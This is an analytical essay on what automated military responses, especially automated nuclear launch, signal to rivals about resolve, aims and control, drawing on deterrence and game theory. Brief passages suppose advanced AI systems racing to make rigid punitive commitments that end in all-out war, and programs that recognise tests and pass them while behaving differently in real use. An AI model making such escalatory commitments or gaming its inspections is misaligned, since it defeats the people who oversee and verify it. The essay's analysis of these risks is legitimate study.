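# What automated response systems signal to adversaries

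## What an automated response is and how an adversary reads it

An automated response is an action against a rival that a system starts when preset conditions occur, with little or no human decision at that moment. Landmines are an old, crude example. Others include trading programs that respond to a competitor's price in milliseconds and computers that could launch nuclear weapons after detecting an attack. Governments and companies adopt such systems for speed, or so that the response will come even if nobody survives to order it. Their rivals draw conclusions from the deployment about the people responsible for it.

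Those conclusions can differ widely. Suppose a nuclear-armed state announces that its missiles will launch automatically if its sensors detect an incoming strike. The announcement is consistent with four different readings. One foreign government may conclude that the state means its threats, and another that it plans to take a neighbour's territory and use the missiles to deter anyone from intervening. A third may conclude that the state fears a surprise attack, and a fourth that it is reckless to rely on software that nobody has tried in a real war.

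In 1959, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman against sending tanks to defend Berlin. "Our rockets will fly automatically," he said, and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically". Harriman's account appeared in *Life* magazine as "My Alarming Interview with Khrushchev". The French general Pierre Gallois thought the outburst showed a shrewd grasp of deterrence, not madness. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, that the repetition might have intimidated somebody, but that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles that could reach Washington at the time.

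### The parts of the system

An automated response has five parts: a sensor, a trigger condition, an authorisation, an action and an override. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* raises the possibility that states will threaten automated fire against anyone who enters their airspace or contested waters. For an air-defence battery on a disputed border, the sensor is a radar, and the trigger condition might be that an unidentified aircraft has flown more than ten kilometres past the line. The authorisation is the permission to fire, which a commander gave in advance by switching the battery to automatic mode. The action is the missile launch, and the override lets a person stop the launch once the aircraft has crossed.

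An automatic system can fire without human authorisation, while a semi-automatic one may detect, check or transmit by itself but needs a person to take at least one step before anything fires. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) defines automated nuclear use as use by a computer system that, once on, could launch without further human intervention. By that standard, the Soviet Union's Perimeter system was semi-automatic, because it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

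Schwartz and Horowitz point out that even a fully automatic system needs somebody to design it, switch it on and, if the programming allows, refrain from overriding it. Automation therefore moves the human decision earlier, before the person deciding can know the circumstances in which the system will act. Engineers can write the trigger condition as a fixed rule, which another engineer can read, or train a machine-learning program on past data, in which case even the deployer may struggle to say exactly what will set it off.

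A rival can observe some of these parts more easily than others. Satellites can photograph a radar and a launcher, but the authorisation and the override exist mostly in software and standing orders. A government could make a semi-automatic system automatic by deleting a single step, and satellite images would not show the change. The rival therefore has to guess at the features that matter most to it.

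### Three questions

The adversary has to guess three things about the deployer. The first is its resolve, meaning its willingness to carry out a threat despite the consequences. The second is its aims, in particular whether it seeks gains at the adversary's expense or only its own security. The third is its control, meaning its ability to make the system act only when intended and to call it off.

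Automation most directly affects resolve. A leader who threatens nuclear war may be too afraid of the consequences to follow through when the moment comes, but a program has no such fear unless its designers build in an equivalent.

Aims are harder to read. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, who studied more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to learn how governments judge their adversaries, sorts perceived intentions into three kinds. Expansionist states are determined to extend their power. Opportunistic states would like more power but will not pursue it when they expect to lose a lot by trying, and status quo states want only to keep what they have. A system that retaliates automatically could be useful to any of them. An article in War on the Rocks cites a proposal by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin for an American "dead hand", meant to deter nuclear attacks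 on Washington. It then describes a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia or Poland and uses an automated nuclear threat to keep NATO out.

Control matters because a rival that misjudges it may treat an accident as a decision. People tend to see intention where there is none, as Just Security observes. If the border battery shoots down an airliner because of a faulty rule, the other side must judge whether it was deliberate, probably within hours and with poor information.

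A deployer cannot easily give reassuring answers to all three questions at once. Removing the override makes an adversary more confident that the response will come, but less confident that anyone could stop a mistaken one. Looking fully rational and in control of one's country does not always help, which Schelling called a paradox of deterrence.

### What the threat is for

How much each answer matters depends on the deployer's goal. Deterrence uses a threat to keep a rival from starting something, while compellence, Schelling's term, uses a threat to make the rival do something, such as withdraw from a territory. A trip-wire suits deterrence well because the side that sets it can wait indefinitely and leave the first move to the other. Compellence is harder to write into a preset rule because it needs a deadline, a definite demand and a way to stop the punishment once the rival complies.

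Both kinds of threat depend on assurance, the promise not to carry out the threat if the rival complies. In Schelling's example, a gunman's warning, "One more step and I shoot," deters only if it also implies that he won't shoot if the other person stops. A rival that expects an attack whatever it does has a reason to strike first. Doubts about control over a system weaken assurance because the system might fire by mistake even if the rival complies.

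A state might automate nuclear retaliation to protect its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. One threat to that capability is decapitation, an attack meant to kill a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces so that surviving missiles are never ordered to launch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026) treats a chain of command that can survive a surprise attack as part of what dissuades an enemy from launching one. The United States tries to make its chain of command survivable through redundancy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites estimates of some 250 ground, space and airborne systems in the American command network. Automation is another way to guard against decapitation, and a purely defensive state could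 want it, which is one reason a state's aims are so difficult to infer.

### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis divided the evidence that rivals use into signals and indices. Signals are statements or actions that a government uses to create an impression, and many of them require no sacrifice. Indices are evidence that observers trust because it seems too hard to fake, or too much a part of what the government is. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), equates signals and indices with what scholars now call "cheap talk" and "costly signals". The match is close but not exact, because a government sends a costly signal deliberately but may give off an index without knowing that anyone is looking.

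Khrushchev's chorus was a signal, whereas a computer wired to Soviet launchers would have been an index if American intelligence had found one. For automated systems generally, the announcement is a signal, and the indices include test firings, the layout of communications lines and the number of officers still on duty at the launch site. A malfunction is also an unwelcome index of how much control the deployer has.

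A government that knows which indices its rivals watch can fake them. An index also means something only to an observer with a theory about it. In Yarhi-Milo's example, an official who believes that troubled regimes start wars to distract their citizens will treat riots in a rival's capital as a warning of aggression, while a colleague who rejects that theory will learn nothing from them.

### Four kinds of costly signal

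A government that wants rivals to believe a deliberate message can attach a cost to it. A costly signal is informative because a sender of another type, such as a bluffer, would find it too costly to copy. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two kinds, tying hands and sinking costs. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that they differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the final cost depends on carrying out the threat. These two binary properties make four combinations, and Quek named the two missing ones installment costs and reducible costs.

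| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of carrying out the threat | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender escapes the cost, which falls only on those who back down | A public threat that voters would punish a leader for abandoning |
| Sunk | Now | None | Building a nuclear base in an ally's territory |
| Installment | Later | None | Guarding and running that base year after year |
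| Reducible | Now | The sender recovers some of the value | Bomb shelters for civilians, which make a war less costly if it comes |

The base appears twice because real signals are usually mixtures. Slantchev argues that military moves in general both sink costs and tie hands. An automated response could combine all four types. The sensors and launchers are sunk costs, and upkeep is an installment cost. Leaving out the override ties the deployer's hands, just as throwing away the steering wheel commits a driver in a game of chicken. Shelters dug at the same time would be a reducible cost. Risk is the least obvious component. Quek counts the danger of accident, misuse and loss of control among the installment costs of keeping nuclear weapons abroad, and suggests that rivals may notice it more than the money. A state that leaves an automated system switched on runs that danger every day, which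 helps make the signal costly but also makes the state look reckless.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, but the ability to tie hands creates a greater risk of war. Leaders in the model never bluff with either signal, and Fearon left open the question of why real leaders sometimes seem to.

Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults. Each read that Country X had threatened war over territory and sent a signal whose cost was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, then judged how likely X was to follow through. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs raised credibility only at the highest level, while reducible costs raised it even at the low level. The respondents were judging bare numbers attached to unnamed countries, so the result shows how people reason without the other information a real crisis would provide.

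An adversary also can't tell from an action's cost alone why a government took it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced the evacuation of military families from the American base at Guantanamo. Quek interprets this as a reducible cost that made the threat of war more believable, because fewer Americans would now die in the fighting. The Japan Times' *Decoding intentions behind AI* (2023), by contrast, notes that a government may evacuate civilians only as a precaution, and its adversary may mistake this for a step toward war. If the government holds back, its allies can likewise mistake that for abandonment.

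### How far a deployment should change a rival's mind

Suppose an observer thinks a state is either expansionist or merely fearful, and puts the probability that it is expansionist at 0.3. The state then deploys an automated response system. To update that probability using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, the observer also needs to estimate how likely each type of state is to deploy such a system.

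If both types would deploy equally often, say six times in ten, the revised probability is (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7), which is 0.3 again. The observer has learned nothing about aims. If expansionist states would deploy with probability 0.8 and fearful ones with probability 0.2, the sum changes:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The observer now thinks expansion more likely than not. The belief changes only because the two types of state deploy at different rates, and only the ratio between those rates matters. Rates of 0.08 and 0.02 would give the same 0.63, so rarity alone does not make a deployment informative. High cost alone does not either. If a frightened state would pay for a system costing billions as readily as a greedy one, seeing it deployed would leave the belief at 0.3.

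The rule also applies to a state that could have deployed and did not. Under the 0.8 and 0.2 rates, suspicion of that state would fall from 0.3 to about 0.10. If the rates were equal, it would stay at 0.3.

An observer can run the same calculation separately for resolve and for control, and one deployment may shift those beliefs considerably while leaving the belief about aims unchanged. The rates are hard to estimate because too few states have built automated nuclear retaliation for anyone to count cases, so observers fall back on theory. An analyst who believes that frightened states are the ones that automate would swap the two rates and move from 0.3 to about 0.10, while a colleague using the original rates would move from 0.3 to 0.63. The result also depends on the starting belief. With the original rates, an observer who initially put the chance of expansionism at 0.6 would finish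 at 0.86.

Real officials may not revise their beliefs this way. Yarhi-Milo argues that some keep their views despite costly evidence to the contrary, and that hawks tend to explain away an adversary's reassuring acts as deception or domestic politics. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found a milder version of this problem when they presented hypothetical signals to members of the Israeli parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved a state looked, but the legislators differed considerably in how credible they found the signals. These differences correlated with their general outlook on foreign policy, not with their military or political experience.

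## Automation as a commitment: when removing choice makes a threat believable

Carrying out a threat usually hurts the side that made it, which gives a rival reason to doubt the threat. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, listed four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will lose if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Automating the response is one way to bind oneself, and the game of chicken shows why that can work.

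### Chicken

Two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves loses. The table gives each outcome a value in arbitrary units, with A's payoff first.

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| **A drives on** | 10, −10 | −1,000, −1,000 |

B does better by driving on if he expects A to swerve (10 instead of 0), and by swerving if he expects A to drive on (−10 instead of −1,000). Each driver therefore wants to convince the other that he will not yield, but saying so does not prove it.

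Now suppose A throws the steering wheel out of the window while B is watching. A can no longer swerve, so the top row of the table disappears. B must choose between −10 and −1,000, so B swerves. A has gained by having fewer options, but only because B saw A throw the wheel away. If B had been looking at the dashboard, B might have driven on, and A would have given up the ability to swerve and gained nothing.

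Schwartz and Horowitz compare automated launch with other ways of giving up some control over a launch, such as putting missiles on hair-trigger alert or giving junior officers authority to fire. Under those other policies, a person must still decide to launch, and a rival can hope that this person will back down. Giving a computer launch authority removes that decision, so it seems to make a threat credible even when carrying it out would be irrational. In Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiments in the United Kingdom, automated threats tended to look more credible.

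### Leaving something to chance

Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), described a different solution, which leaves people in charge. A threat ordinarily has to take the form "I will", because "I may" admits that the threatener still has a choice. The exception is a "threat that leaves something to chance", where even the threatener can't be sure whether disaster will follow. In a crisis, forces go on alert, and a false alarm or a misread manoeuvre could start a war that neither government chose. A rival that provokes the crisis has to consider this risk even if it is certain that nobody would start the war on purpose.

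Schelling imagined threatening a rival with a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war. If the rival goes ahead anyway, the side that made the threat still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding war, whereas a side that had threatened certain war would have to fight or lose credibility. If no war follows, that doesn't discredit the threat, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't prove the game is safe.

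A government can raise this kind of risk by acting in ways that leave everyone less sure of keeping the conflict under control, such as handing launch authority to an untried computer. It can't create the risk just by announcing it. Schelling joked about telling an enemy that one was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and 7 per cent ready today.

Automation only partly fits Schelling's idea of threatening a risk of punishment rather than a certainty. With a perfectly reliable machine, punishment is certain, so the deployer cannot escape by luck if the rival has misunderstood the threat or cannot stop its own troops. With an unreliable machine, punishment is only a risk, but some of that risk remains even when the rival complies.

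### What the attacker must believe

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an unpunished attack and lose 1,000 from a punished one. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to punishment, and assume for now that only the machine could retaliate. Attacking then has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, and doing nothing is worth 0, so the attacker should hold back once *p* exceeds 10/1,010, or about 1%.

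To reach a figure that high, the attacker must think it likely enough that the system exists, that somebody has switched it on, and that nobody can or will override it. These probabilities multiply. An attacker that puts them at 50%, 20% and 20% gets 2% and does not attack. If it puts the last one at only 5%, the product falls to 0.5% and it attacks.

The most basic requirement is that the rival knows the system exists, since a machine it has never heard of cannot affect its calculation. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept Perimeter secret. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a deployer could signal that its system is on by staging a demonstration, making a public statement or sending a private message. A demonstration shows that the machine works, but the deployer could switch it off the next day.

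The absence of an override is probably the hardest part to prove, because an inspector who finds no switch can't easily rule out a hidden one. Rivals also know that leaders may be reluctant to give up control over nuclear war and so have a strong reason to keep a hidden override.

Schwartz and Horowitz's theory requires only that the rival give the claim some probability above zero. That makes the threat more credible, but it stops an attack only if the probability exceeds the attacker's threshold, which depends on the stakes. An attacker with 500 to gain would need to put the chance of punishment above 33% to be deterred. Fear also raises the threshold. If an attacker with less to gain expects the deployer to strike first sooner or later, so that doing nothing leaves it 200 worse off on average, it will attack unless it puts the chance of punishment above 21%. An automated system that makes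 a rival feel less safe can therefore lose some of its deterrent effect.

A threshold of 1% also weakens the case for automation. Few governments could be 99% sure that a human leader whose country they had just attacked would not retaliate. If a rival already sees a 5% chance of human retaliation, it has enough reason to hold back, and automation adds nothing. Automation makes a difference where human retaliation seems extremely unlikely, as it might over a minor interest, or where the attacker has a great deal to gain. It could also matter if the attacker is counting on killing the country's leaders before they can order a response.

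### What the deployer risks

The deployer has to set any deterrent benefit against the chance that the machine fires by mistake. Over a given period, the system is worth having only if

(fall in the probability of attack) × (harm from an attack) > (probability of an unintended launch) × (harm from that launch).

Suppose the machine cuts the risk of attack from 1% a year to 0.5%, and an attack would do 1,000 units of harm. The machine then prevents an expected 5 units of harm a year. If an unintended launch would also do 1,000 units of harm, because the victim would fire back, the machine reduces expected harm overall only if its chance of launching by mistake is below 0.5% a year. If an unintended launch would do 2,000 units of harm, the limit is 0.25%. Over thirty years, a 0.5% annual chance of an unintended launch becomes about a 14% chance of at least one.

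Schelling worked out a related case in which the threatener runs the same risk of inflicting punishment whether or not the rival complies. If the rival gains 1 by defying the threat and escaping punishment, but loses X if punished, the threatener needs a probability of punishment just above 1/(1 + X). With X at 100, that is the same 1% as before. But if the threatener gains 1 from compliance and loses X or more by punishing a rival that has complied, no probability works, because any risk high enough to deter the rival is too high for the threatener to accept. The owner of a launch system that could not tell an attack from a false alarm would be in this position, since a nuclear exchange could harm the owner as much as the rival. The case for automation therefore depends on the machine's ability to tell the two apart.

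Nobody knows how well a machine would do that. Schwartz and Horowitz note that there is little real data on nuclear war to train one on. They also point to the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, whose failures contributed to fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. Estimating how much automation would lower the probability of attack is no easier, and automation could even make a frightened rival more likely to attack.

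Once the rival thinks the machine is likely enough to fire that the threat deters it, making the machine more certain to fire adds no deterrence, but the danger of a false alarm remains. The deployer's safest policy would be to convince the rival that the machine is on and then leave it off.

### When the rival's view is slightly blurred

Theoretical models of commitment usually assume that one side moves first and the other sees that move perfectly. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) kept the first mover but made the observation slightly unreliable, and the advantage of moving first vanished.

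In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) tested the idea with a simple game. They used neutral labels, but the game can be retold as a threat. A leader decides whether to commit, and a follower then decides whether to yield. The payoffs are in Deutschmarks, with the leader's listed first.

| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader commits** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
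| **Leader holds back** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

A follower who can clearly see whether the leader has committed will yield to a leader who has, because yielding earns the follower 2.40 and resisting earns 0.80. The follower will resist a leader who has not committed. The leader therefore commits and earns 4.80 instead of 3.20.

Suppose the follower sees only a report of the leader's move, and the report is wrong one time in a hundred. If the follower is certain that the leader commits, any report to the contrary must be an error, so the follower ignores it and yields anyway. But then the leader can secretly hold back and collect 6.40, so the follower's certainty can't last. If neither player randomizes, the only stable outcome is for the leader to hold back and the follower to resist, which is also what would happen if neither could see the other's move.

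With an automated response, the deployer holds back by leaving the machine off. If a rival were so sure the machine was on that it ignored all evidence that the machine was off, the deployer would have no reason to risk switching it on.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding random choices. His game always has another equilibrium, in which the players randomise, and it comes close to the original first-mover outcome when the noise is small. In Huck and Müller's version with 1% noise, the leader commits 99% of the time. The follower always yields after a report of commitment, and yields about 49% of the time after a report that the leader held back. Because the leader does occasionally hold back, the follower has a reason to take such reports seriously, and this makes holding back unattractive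 enough to keep it rare. The leader earns about 4.78 on average, almost the full 4.80. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, reached a similar result for a wider class of games. Barring special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the noise-free game survives a little noise.

After some practice, people in the laboratory mostly behaved as van Damme and Hurkens would expect. With 1% noise, 13 of Huck and Müller's 20 leaders committed in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14, and in a longer session with 11 leaders it rose from 3 to 9 by the tenth round. Followers generally treated the report as if it were true, and leaders learned to rely on that.

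This is good evidence that a little noise need not destroy a commitment, but the conditions were favorable. The students knew the exact error rate and had several rounds to learn, whereas a government facing an automated arsenal might have to judge correctly the first time. The closest comparison is probably the first round at 10% noise, in which most leaders held back.

Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, also found that in many standard games even a small cost of observing the leader makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if the follower could see nothing. The reasoning resembles Bagwell's, since a follower who is already sure of the leader's move won't pay to check it. This result also depends on the details of the model. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, let the follower in a contest choose how precise a signal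 to buy, and found an equilibrium with random choices that fully preserves the value of commitment. For a deployer, these models mean that the value of commitment depends on a rival's intelligence service continuing to find it worthwhile to look.

Complete secrecy is worse for the deployer. In a 1991 paper on agents who play games on behalf of others, the economist Michael Katz studied contracts that rivals cannot observe. A firm might hire a manager and pay him to start price wars, much as a state might build a machine to retaliate. If the rival can see the contract, it may back off. If it can't, the firm may as well instruct the manager to respond in the firm's best interest to whatever the rival is likely to do, and the rival will expect that. Hiring the manager then changes nothing, unless something other than the contract, such as his fear of risk, affects how he behaves.

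### When both sides automate

If both drivers in a game of chicken throw out their steering wheels, they crash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents who judge actions only by their consequences are under pressure to make similarly risky commitments. Such an agent gives in when it learns that another has committed, because resisting would only make things worse, and it exploits others who give in for the same reason. Each agent therefore wants to commit before learning what the other has done.

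Kokotajlo had in mind advanced AI systems that can rewrite their own code. In the argument, "before" refers to what an agent has learned, not to clock time. Commitments that agents make without knowing about each other may clash. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies heavily but use slightly different formulas for what counts as a reasonable demand. When they meet, they end up in all-out war.

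In the chicken table, a driver is better off throwing out the wheel without looking only if the chance that the other driver has already done so is below 1%. Two governments could each put the chance that low and both be wrong if neither had detected the other's automated system. The most dangerous period may be between when one government switches its system on and when its rival finds out.

The game of Chicken exaggerates the danger in one respect, because two machines that fire only in retaliation can face each other for years without incident. They end up fighting if their trigger conditions overlap, such as when both fire on any foreign warship in the same strait. They also fight if one launches after a false alarm and the other correctly detects the attack. If each has a 0.5% chance of an unintended launch in a year, the chance that at least one of them starts a war that year is about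 1%.

A later essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), argued that there is not much time pressure. An agent can refuse to look at the other side's commitment until it has chosen its own, and it can choose a moderate one. In the essay's example, two sides each claim 51% of a pie and commit to destroying part of the other's share in proportion to the overlap. Both end up with 47%, a modest loss compared with destroying the whole pie.

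The essay's author later reported a possibly fatal flaw in this advice. An agent following it might still make an exception for opponents that had committed stubbornly without knowing about the exception, and giving in to them would again reward stubbornness. A reply to the essay suggests that targets should punish the original decision to make an unfair demand, even when this leaves them worse off. For example, a target that considers 50% fair could accept a demand for 70% slightly less than five times in seven. The opponent would then average less than 50% and gain nothing by committing early. This remedy also depends on what each side can see, because the opponent has to know about the policy when it commits.

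### Programs that can read each other

A machine can also make its action depend on the other side's machine. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) applies this idea to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. For example, mutual cooperation might earn each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0.

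Each player submits a computer program that can read the opponent's program and then chooses a move. If both submit a program that cooperates when the two texts are identical and defects otherwise, they both earn 3. A player who submits anything else will face defection and earn at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. The players cooperate in a single encounter, without a reputation to protect or a court to enforce a promise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea to papers from the 1980s.

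Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable set of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others were trying to hold its payoff down. That includes very lopsided bargains, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so mutual inspection makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Comparing texts is an unreliable way to cooperate, since one stray character could make two otherwise identical programs defect. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a more reliable approach, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes. The program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its action. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of them cooperates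 outright and the chain ends. If the probability of cooperating outright is 5%, that takes about 20 steps on average.

Two states might use the same principle to restrain their automated weapons, programming each system to hold fire as long as the other's code rules out a first strike. Conditional commitments already exist in commerce. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites legal contracts and shops that promise to match a competitor's price. Price matching can keep prices at the level a monopolist would charge, so cooperation between the parties may harm everyone else.

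Tennenholtz assumes that each program can read the whole of the other, which rival militaries are unlikely to allow. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs that have only partial information about each other. They proved that if both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, the stable outcomes without randomisation are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. In their experiments with the same game, however, players could sustain more cooperation when transparency was greater.

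Inspectors must therefore be able to tell how the program will actually behave. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of testing a program from the outside. If the program can distinguish tests from real use, it can pass every test and then behave differently. Inspectors who feed recorded radar tracks into an air-defence battery would learn little if its software could recognise the recordings. They would learn more from reading the code, provided they could confirm that the battery was running it and would still be running it after they left. Few governments would agree to this, partly because a rival that can read the trigger condition can also plan an attack that stops just short of meeting it.

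## What automation says about aims: aggression, fear or caution

An irrevocable threat shows that a state will fight, but not what it wants. Two governments with very different aims could use the same automated system to make one. A government that would launch every missile it has if foreign troops reached its capital endangers only countries that plan to march there. A government equally ready to fight for a province it seized last year endangers whoever wants the province back, and perhaps the neighbour whose land it wants next.

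In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) divides a state's goals into content and intensity. Content is the distance between the outcome the state wants and the one its rival wants. Intensity, which bargaining theorists usually call resolve, is how much the state cares about closing that distance. Two states that want the same outcome can both care about it intensely without conflict. If they want different outcomes, the one that cares more will demand more and fight sooner. Proof of resolve therefore makes a state's aims look more threatening whenever a rival already suspects that the two sides want different things.

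### The security dilemma

A rival that tried to infer aims from the weapon instead would find it difficult, for a reason Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, even if it wants nothing from them. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built a fleet of its own before the First World War, the British believed it was meant for use against them.

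Jervis compared the problem to a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag, which is what each wants most. But a hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit does better to chase a rabbit himself, so suspicion alone can ruin the hunt. States also worry that a peaceful government cannot bind its successors.

How bad the security dilemma gets depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether outsiders can tell preparations to attack from preparations to defend.

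| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Even contented states have reason to strike first | States alarm one another, but each can probably make itself safe enough |
| **Preparations look different** | Peaceful states can recognise one another and get warning of aggression, though conquest is still possible | The most stable case |

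Jervis classed fortifications and warning systems as defensive, and weapons that depend on surprise as almost always offensive. Nuclear weapons reversed some of these labels. Since neither superpower could shield its population, a force aimed at the other's cities was defensive, because a state could credibly use it only in response to an attack on itself or its closest allies. Defences for one's own cities were offensive, because a state that no longer feared retaliation could try to change the status quo. Land-based missiles fitted neither category, since they could destroy cities in revenge or enemy missiles in a first strike.

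### Three automatic systems

A computer that launches only after nuclear warheads have exploded on the deployer's soil is defensive by Jervis's standard. It doesn't make a first strike more effective, and a rival that never attacks has little to fear from it, provided that the sensors can't mistake an accident or a terrorist bomb for an attack. But an aggressor could also want this system, as insurance against a strike on its leaders while its army is fighting in a neighboring country.

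A computer that launches on warning is harder to classify. Its radars and satellites are defensive, and the motive is usually to save missiles that would not survive an attack. However, missiles that can launch within minutes of an alarm can also be used in a surprise attack. A rival sees the same alert forces whether the deployer plans to retaliate or strike first, and every false alarm puts it at risk even if it accepts that the deployer is acting only out of fear.

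The third system enforces a red line around conquered land, as in the scenario where Russia makes a nuclear threat to keep NATO out of Estonia or Poland. It works like a fort, since it harms only those who cross the line. The conquest itself shows aggression, and it was visible before anyone installed the system. The system makes the conquest harder to reverse.

This case also weakens Jervis's reason for calling retaliatory forces defensive. He argued that using them would do a state so much harm that it could credibly threaten to do so only over a vital interest. If automation does make irrational threats believable, a state could threaten retaliation to protect a minor gain. Rivals could then no longer assume that the same weapons were only for defending the homeland.

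The trigger condition therefore matters more than the hardware. Because rivals can't see it, automation pushes states towards the top row of the table.

### How a peaceful state can reassure a rival

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) modelled how a state could prove its good intentions by taking a risk. A trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side, and an untrustworthy one prefers exploitation. Neither side knows which type it is facing. A state can make itself vulnerable for a while, for example by switching off an automatic launch system, and see whether the other side takes advantage.

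An example with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose the state sees a 20% chance that its rival will exploit the gesture. If the rival does not, a trustworthy state gains 50 from the cooperation that follows, while an untrustworthy state gains only 20 from winning the rival's confidence. Let *L* be what the state loses if the rival exploits the gesture. The trustworthy state will make the gesture if 0.8 × 50 is greater than 0.2 × *L*, so *L* must be below 200. For the untrustworthy state, *L* must be below 80. Only a trustworthy state would therefore make a gesture that risks losing 150, so the rival can infer that a state that makes one is trustworthy.

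Reassurance can work even when suspicion is high. If the chance of exploitation is 60%, the two limits fall to about 33 and 13, so a gesture that risks 20 is enough. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the signalling effects it predicts.

Kydd's central condition is that trustworthy states must be willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. But an untrustworthy state might gain so much by lulling its rival and attacking later that it would accept a larger risk than a trustworthy one. No gesture would then distinguish them. Yoder thinks this is a common problem with rising powers. A hostile state that expects to be much stronger in ten years has a strong reason to behave well now, because showing hostility early might provoke others into stopping its rise.

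Kydd's model implies that when a state with many missile submarines hidden at sea gives up an automatic trigger, its rivals learn little, because the state risks little by doing so. The same step would be much more convincing from a state that fears decapitation, but that state would also run the greatest risk by taking it.

### Reassuring and bargaining at the same time

A state trying to reassure others wants them to think its goals are compatible with theirs, so a hostile state will pretend to want less than it does. In coercive bargaining, a state wants its rival to think it will fight for the disputed prize, so it may pretend to care more than it does. An observer should therefore suspect exaggerated friendliness in reassurance and exaggerated hostility in bargaining.

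Yoder argues that honest states also have to give up more to reassure an adversary than to threaten one. A government that intends to fight can tie its hands without sacrificing anything, but a peaceful government usually has to disarm, forgo an advantage or rely on others, which leaves it more vulnerable to third parties. A peaceful government will also find it harder to tie its hands, because voters who would punish a leader for abandoning a threat often don't mind if the leader breaks a promise of restraint to an adversary. If honest states send only weak signals of peaceful intent, hostile states can easily copy them.

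A state that would certainly retaliate anyway gives up little by automating its retaliation, apart from the risk of error. A state that chooses not to automate may have to accept a greater risk of a strike that kills its leaders before they can order retaliation, and its rival may not notice its restraint.

Often the observer can't tell which issue is behind a policy. Yoder lists four possible reasons for China's push to control the South China Sea: natural resources, regional military power, control of commerce and national identity. The United States has much less to fear from a China that wants the fish and oil than from one that wants to command the trade routes, but the ships and island bases look the same in either case. Nazi Germany exploited this ambiguity in the 1930s, when it said it was expanding to reunite ethnic Germans.

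States that bargain openly have more reason to be honest about their priorities, because they want concessions on the issues they value most. In the 1960s the United States admitted that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable. For the same reason, a narrow trigger condition would be more informative than a broad one. A system that fires only after a nuclear strike on the capital shows a rival what its owner is prepared to fight for, as long as the rival can confirm the condition. If the threat is to respond automatically to any attack on "vital interests", the rival has to guess which interests count.

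### Automation as evidence of fear

Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. Armed forces want systems that work, and leaders generally want to keep control over escalation. A government would therefore normally accept an unreliable machine only if the alternative looked worse, such as losing its entire arsenal in a surprise attack.

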